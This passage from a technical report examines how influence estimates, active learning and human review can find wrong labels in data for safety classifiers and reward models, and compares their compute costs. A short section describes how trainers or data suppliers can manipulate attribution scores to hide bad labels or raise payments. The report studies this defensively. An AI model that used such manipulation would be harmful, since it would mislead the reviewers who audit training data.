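Inputs that confuse a model often confuse people too, so choosing difficult inputs for labeling may produce more wrong labels. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared eight image classifiers with human votes on facial expressions and common objects.

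| | Faces | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| People disagreed, when the models disagreed | 88% | 85% |
| People disagreed, when the models agreed | 59% | 60% |
| Models disagreed, when people disagreed | 54% | 22% |

The first two rows support the idea that the same inputs are difficult for people and models, but the last row shows how often the models agreed on images on which people disagreed. Each object image had about 50 voters, and a single dissenting vote counted as disagreement, so many of these images were probably not very ambiguous. Correlations between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. The relationship could be different for text about abuse.

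Wrong labels can cancel the advantage of a good selection rule. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of randomly selected inputs and 20% of those the rule selects, and each wrong label undoes the benefit of one right label. Out of 1,000 labels, random selection then yields a net 900 useful labels and the rule yields 600. The rule's labels would have to be 1.5 times as valuable on average to improve the model as much as the random ones.

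Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, changed the selection rule to allow for such errors. They started with rules that spread labels over the whole pool and treat each labelled image as representing its neighbours. If the label is wrong, the whole neighbourhood is badly represented. Their method repeatedly does the following:

1. Look for labels that are probably wrong, for instance because models trained on the other labels disagree with them.
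2. Treat the neighbourhoods of those images as if nobody had labelled them.
3. Choose new images from the least represented neighbourhoods.

The method improved accuracy on image datasets in which the researchers had changed 20% to 80% of the labels. It sends annotators a similar image instead of the same one, on the assumption that the same person would probably repeat the mistake. That is a reason to give relabelling to someone new. Difficult images also tend to cluster, so sampling a neighbourhood again can produce more wrong labels. A version that gave less priority to such neighbourhoods generally did best on a dataset with real human errors, though only by a small margin.

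How well a selection method works also depends on how many labels the budget allows. Shafir and colleagues note that uncertainty sampling works better with hundreds of labels per class, while choosing typical examples works better with only a few. At the wrong budget, either method can do worse than random selection, so a test of influence-based selection should report results at several budgets.

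Another option is to match inputs to annotators. Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, assume that the chance of a wrong label rises with the model's uncertainty and falls with the annotator's accuracy. Their method assigns inputs to annotators to minimize the worst expected error, and collects only one label per input. It had the highest or nearly the highest accuracy in most of their tests. But the figures for people and models above suggest that the model's uncertainty only roughly predicts which inputs people will find difficult.

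### Disagreement about policy

Annotators can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, distinguish errors from plausible differences in judgement, and criticise relabelling methods for treating all disagreement as error. Suppose 60% of qualified annotators would call a certain joke harassment. A single label would be "harassment" 60% of the time, and the majority of five labels would be "harassment" 68% of the time. Collecting a hundred labels would measure the split accurately but would not change it.

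Uncertainty sampling works poorly on inputs that people disagree about. It keeps choosing inputs similar to the joke even when the classifier's score of 0.6 correctly reflects how people judge it. Gruber and colleagues describe a method by Baumler and colleagues (2023) that trains a model to predict how much annotators will disagree, then chooses the inputs for which predicted disagreement differs most from the classifier's uncertainty. An input would rank high if it divides people but the classifier is confident, or if people agree on it but the classifier is uncertain.

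To tell mistakes from disagreement, a developer could ask annotators to explain their labels and have others judge whether each explanation is valid, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did in 2024. A label with no valid explanation is probably a mistake. If two conflicting labels both have valid explanations, the policy is probably unclear, and whoever is responsible for it has to decide. Zhang and colleagues made such a decision when they set a rule about insults to men.

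Unresolved disagreement among annotators also affects the test set, because no model can match every annotator on a post they label differently. The developer could have several annotators label each post in part of the test set and report results separately for the posts on which they agreed. For the other posts, the developer could compare the classifier's score with the share of annotators who chose each label.

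### Finding unknown harms

A reference set of known failures helps little with a new kind of abuse. Min and colleagues found that it also helps little with a known bias when the examples come from a different source. User reports are also an incomplete guide. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because people don't report content they were looking for.

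Part of the labeling budget should therefore go to randomly chosen inputs, as it did in OpenAI's mix. Labeling random inputs can uncover a harm that nobody has imagined, but only if it is common enough. The chance of at least one example in n labeled inputs is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the harm's share of the traffic. With 1,000 labeled inputs, the chance is 63% for a harm that makes up one input in 1,000, and under 10% for one in 10,000. If 3,000 random inputs contain no examples, the developer can be about 95% confident that the harm's share is below 0.1%.

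The developer can use each new batch of randomly chosen, labeled inputs to test the current model, then add it to the training set for the next model. After that, the batch can't be used as a test again.

Rarer harms require red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. A red team can write a hundred examples of a harm that random sampling would almost never find, and confirmed failures can be added to the reference set. But these examples weren't sampled with a known probability, so they can't be used to estimate how common the harm is, and they cover only what the red team thinks to try.

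### Manipulated scores

Influence scores are less trustworthy when someone has a reason to change them. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) shows that whoever trains a model can alter the scores of some training examples, though not all, while the model's test accuracy looks normal. People who supply data can also affect the scores. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024), attacks on attribution-based payment schemes raised the supplier's payment by at least 185%, partly because many attribution methods tend to rate unusual examples as influential. According to *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026), attribution research rarely considers participants who try to manipulate the scores.

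For a safety model, the main danger is that a manipulated ranking could hide bad labels from reviewers or waste their time on good ones. A developer who buys data shouldn't pay suppliers according to influence scores without other checks. Random audits of the training labels help because a supplier can't avoid them by changing an example's score.

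## What influence estimates cost compared with human labels

Checking labels takes people's time, while influence estimates take GPU time, storage, engineering and a small set of trusted labels. The estimates save money only if all of this costs less than the reviews they make unnecessary.

### The parts of the cost

Let n be the number of training examples, m the number of inputs to score, T the number of tokens in each, N the number of model parameters and k the length of a stored gradient.

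| Part | Grows with |
|---|---|
| One gradient per training example | n × T × N |
| Fitting the curvature | n × T × N, plus the cube of each layer's width for K-FAC |
| Storing the training gradients | n × k |
| One gradient per scored input, and the comparisons | m × T × N, plus n × m × k |
| Repeating the work after retraining | All of the above, once per round |

Jiao and colleagues use a standard estimate that, for a model with N parameters, a forward pass takes 2N operations per token and a backward pass takes another 4N. A gradient needs both passes, so it takes three times the computation of a score, which needs only the forward pass. With LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only small added matrices, the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so a gradient takes twice the computation of a score. Their running times roughly agree with these estimates. Selecting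 from 200,000 examples with an 8-billion-parameter model on one L40S GPU took close to 4 hours with a method that compares the model's internal representations and close to 9 hours with gradient similarity.

Fitting the curvature can take longer than computing the gradients. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed their attribution library on one A40 GPU, with a 410-million-parameter model and 1,024 training texts of 512 tokens. Gradient similarity took 45 seconds, K-FAC 134 and EK-FAC 223. When they compressed each layer's gradient to a 64-by-64 matrix first, the times fell to 41, 54 and 58 seconds, so curvature added only 13 seconds for K-FAC and 17 for EK-FAC.

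Scoring a pool can easily be the largest part of the computation, because a pool is usually much bigger than the training set. At 0.4 seconds per gradient, 15,000 training examples take 1.7 hours and a pool of 500,000 inputs takes 56 hours. A developer can reduce this by first scoring the whole pool with a signal that takes little compute, then computing gradients for only the 20,000 most promising inputs, which would take about 2 hours.

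Stored gradients were computed with the old parameters, so a developer has to recompute them after retraining. Collecting them during training takes less compute than a separate pass afterwards. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which presents another attribution library, estimates that this adds 17% to the training time. But those gradients come from a model that is still changing, so they suit TracIn and not the classical formula. The unlabelled pool isn't part of training, so the developer still has to compute its gradients separately.

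### Storing the gradients

One full gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB in half precision, according to *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*. Min and colleagues used LoRA, so they needed only 160 MB per preference pair, which they compressed to 256 KB. The table shows the total storage at each size for a training set of 15,000 examples.

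| What the developer stores | Per example | 15,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient, 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 240 TB |
| LoRA gradient | 160 MB | 2.4 TB |
| Compressed LoRA gradient | 256 KB | 3.8 GB |
| One-bit projection of a full gradient | Under 16 KB | Under 0.24 GB |

The one-bit method remained competitive with other compression methods that used over 100 times as much storage. Compression also made little difference to Min and colleagues' results. With compression, their AUC was 0.800 for planted length errors and 0.711 for flattery, compared with 0.794 and 0.715 for DataInf without compression.

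Another way to save space uses the same structure as K-FAC. Instead of a layer's full gradient matrix, Liu and colleagues' library can store the layer's input and the gradient at its output for each token in a text. The matrix can be rebuilt exactly from these. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a 200-token post takes 1.6 million numbers to store this way, compared with 16.8 million for the full matrix. The saving disappears at 2,048 tokens.

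*LoRIF* (2026) compresses each layer's gradient to a small matrix, then approximates that matrix with a few pairs of vectors. One pair approximates a 32-by-32 matrix with 64 numbers instead of 1,024. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses this size to trace losses of safety back to training data. *LoRIF* reports estimating influence for a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples without recomputing the training gradients for each new batch of outputs.

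A developer who knows in advance which outputs to study doesn't need to store the training gradients. Quirke and colleagues' library can compare each gradient with those outputs as soon as it is computed, then discard it. This works well for finding wrong labels, which uses one fixed reference set. Stored gradients are more useful for active learning, where new inputs keep arriving.

### Measured running times

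Min and colleagues processed 100,000 preference pairs with a reference set of 1,000. Computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and estimating influence then took 92 seconds. DataInf took 28.8 hours because it had to compute its gradients at least twice, since storing them uncompressed would have needed about 16 TB. Min and colleagues trained their reward models on a single A6000 GPU but don't say what hardware they used for these timings.

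Jiao and colleagues report the A6000 GPU-hours used in their search for about 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones. The last row shows the compute used for the model's initial fine-tuning.

| Method | Pythia, 1 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.5 | 1.25 | 8 |
| LESS | 1.5 | 2.5 | 9 |
| DataInf | 1 | 10 | Not feasible |
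| EK-FAC | 4 | 12 | Not feasible |
| Fine-tuning | 4 | 4 | 24 |

For the largest model, gradient similarity cost a third as much as fine-tuning. DataInf took ten times as long on one small model as on another of about the same size. It didn't run on a model with 8 billion parameters, although Min and colleagues ran it on a reward model of that size. Setup evidently affects cost as much as the formula does.

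Liu and colleagues measured much faster scoring on newer hardware. They computed influence scores for Qwen models on four H200 GPUs, using EK-FAC with compressed gradients on 512-token texts. The table converts their throughput into GPU-hours for 15,000 preference pairs (30,000 responses) and for a pool of 500,000 inputs.

| Model size | Texts per second | GPU-hours, 15,000 pairs | GPU-hours, 500,000 inputs |
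|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 337 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 7 billion | 83.9 | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| 32 billion | 16.1 | 2.1 | 35 |
| 110 billion | 5.6 | 6.0 | 99 |

These figures leave out the time to load the model, and the runs compared the texts with at most four outputs. The 7-billion-parameter model took about 0.05 GPU-seconds per text, while Jiao and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model took 2.9 per conversation, about sixty times as long for a model of nearly the same size. The GPUs, text lengths, batch sizes and software all differed, so a published running time doesn't reliably predict a developer's own. A trial on a few hundred examples would give a better estimate.

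Software alone can make a large difference to how long influence estimates take. On one B200 GPU, Liu and colleagues ran uncompressed EK-FAC on a 1.5-billion-parameter model in 447 seconds with their own library and 4,560 seconds with Quirke and colleagues' library, with the same accuracy.

### Whether slower methods are more accurate

Liu and colleagues compared computing time with accuracy on that B200. They trained each model on 512 short texts, then retrained it without each of 50 texts in turn and recorded the loss on 64 held-out texts. Each cell in the table gives the correlation between the estimates and the resulting changes in loss, then the time taken to compute the estimates. The first row shows the method of Deng and colleagues that accounts for the AdamW optimiser, applied to random samples of each layer's gradient.

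| Method | GPT-2, 0.12 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo-3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW method, sampled | 0.76, 28 s | 0.64, 103 s | 0.63, 170 s |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.70, 15 s | 0.42, 50 s | 0.30, 126 s |
| EK-FAC, uncompressed | 0.66, 17 s | 0.43, 447 s | 0.40, 3,444 s |
| TrackStar | 0.52, 34 s | 0.33, 289 s | 0.37, 368 s |
| SOURCE | 0.77, 846 s | 0.28, 28,026 s | Not feasible |
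| MAGIC | 0.83, 1,265 s | Not feasible | Not feasible |

More computation improved accuracy on GPT-2 but not reliably on the larger models. SOURCE took nearly eight hours on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and had the lowest correlation. The test repeats the training run exactly, which favours methods that follow that run. Liu and colleagues were also comparing their own software with a competitor's.

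Quirke and colleagues recommend choosing the method that follows the whole training run as closely as the budget allows. In their GPT-2 test, which used 400 retrained models, the linear datamodelling score was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. They also ran MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model by training only LoRA matrices. Removing the 10% of training tokens with the most influence on a biosecurity test raised the loss on that test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens. LoRA can therefore make the most accurate method practical for a typical safety model, at least for a few important outputs.

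### Cheaper signals

Measuring uncertainty takes almost no extra compute for a deployed harm classifier, because the classifier already scores the traffic. For a reward model, it takes one forward pass per response.

Clustering also takes one forward pass per input, often through an embedding model much smaller than the safety model. The embeddings, unlike gradients, can be reused after the safety model is retrained.

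Last-layer gradients take little more compute to calculate than uncertainty. In a reward model whose last layer is a weighted sum of 4,096 features, the reward's gradient with respect to that layer's weights is the list of features, which the forward pass has already computed. The list takes up 16 KB. The Hessian for that layer has 16.8 million entries and is small enough to invert directly. A developer can therefore compute last-layer leverage for a whole pool without a backward pass, though the result ignores earlier layers.

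Using a language model as the first reviewer can take more computation than estimating influence. Running a 100-billion-parameter model over a post takes about 33 times the computation of a full gradient for a 1-billion-parameter classifier, not counting any explanation the model writes. But the language model needs no curvature estimates, stored gradients or reference set, and its judgements stay valid after the classifier is retrained. Rosser and Lee's language-model judge also found far more of the bad training examples than the influence method EK-FAC did.

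### A break-even calculation

Min and colleagues' reviewers found 47 wrong labels in the 100 pairs that influence estimates ranked highest for length bias, and 13 in 100 random pairs. Finding 47 errors by reviewing random pairs would take about 362 reviews, so using influence saves about 262 reviews. It saves money if the computation costs less than those 262 reviews.

At their rate, 15,000 pairs take about 1.7 hours of computing. If a review takes two minutes, the 262 reviews saved would have taken 8.7 hours, so using influence saves money unless an hour of computing costs more than about five hours of a reviewer's time. At assumed prices of $3 per GPU-hour and $0.50 per review, the computing costs $5 and the saved reviews would have cost $131. The number of reviews saved is uncertain, because 13 errors in 100 pairs is consistent with a true error rate of about 8% to 21%, which puts the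 saving between roughly 120 and 500 reviews.

Labels and staff time matter more to the total cost than computing does. If experts have to label the 50 or so reference pairs needed to search for length errors, the saving disappears once an expert label costs more than 5.2 ordinary reviews. For flattery, where the counts were 55 and 33, influence saved only 67 reviews, and labeling the roughly 100 reference pairs it needed would cost more than that. Min and colleagues avoided this cost by drawing their reference pairs from existing held-out labels. If an engineer spends an eight-hour day setting up the software, that also takes as much time as 240 two-minute reviews.

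These fixed costs matter less when reviewers check more than 100 pairs. Reviewers find fewer errors per pair further down the ranking, but the total saving keeps growing as long as flagged pairs contain more errors than random ones. The table shows how many of 15,000 pairs reviewers would have to read to find 80% of the planted errors, calculated from Min and colleagues' detection rates.

| Order of review | Length | Flattery |
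|---|---|---|
| Random | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Lowest confidence in the label first | 9,700 | 10,600 |
| Most harmful influence first | 5,500 | 7,800 |

The fairer comparison is with confidence, which needs no gradients or reference set. Influence still saves about 4,200 reviews for length and 2,800 for flattery, far more than the fixed costs. However, developers may not want reviewers to read that far down the ranking. If correcting a label is worth ten reviews to the developer, reviewers should stop when fewer than one in ten of the latest pairs is wrong.

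No study has measured how many labels influence saves when it is used to choose new inputs for safety models, so we can only calculate how many it would have to save to break even. Suppose each round scores 500,000 inputs and sends 2,000 to labellers. At the prices assumed above, computing gradients at Min and colleagues' rate would cost the same as 333 labels per round, so influence would have to reduce the labels needed by about 17%. At the speed of Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, a 2% reduction would be enough, although H200s may cost more than the assumed $3 an hour.

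### Where computing cost is a real barrier

Computing cost is no barrier for small fine-tuned classifiers. A model with 0.5 billion parameters needs less than two H200 GPU-hours to process 500,000 inputs, and the cost would stay low even with weekly retraining.

For large reward models, memory is a bigger problem than running time. On a machine with eight A100 GPUs, Quirke and colleagues could run gradient similarity on models of up to 72 billion parameters, but EK-FAC only up to 14 billion. Compression avoids this limit, as Liu and colleagues showed at 110 billion parameters. Restricting the estimate to LoRA matrices or the last layer also avoids it. The remaining cost is modest compared with that of a large labelling project.

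Estimating influence takes much more computation for pretraining data. Jiao and colleagues spent about 80 L40S GPU-hours computing gradient similarity for 1 million texts, or 2 billion tokens, with a 1-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would take about 390,000 GPU-hours, and a larger model would take proportionally more. The benefit was small. They compared gradient similarity, random selection and a simple classifier of educational value by using each to select a tenth of the texts for further training. In the later of two training stages, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 50.3% with gradient similarity, 49.8% with random selection and 50.6% with the classifier. Selection and training together took 11 times as much computation with gradient similarity as with random selection, and 1.07 times as much with the classifier. Safety teams can usually avoid this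 computation because the human labels they want to check are in the much smaller fine-tuning set.
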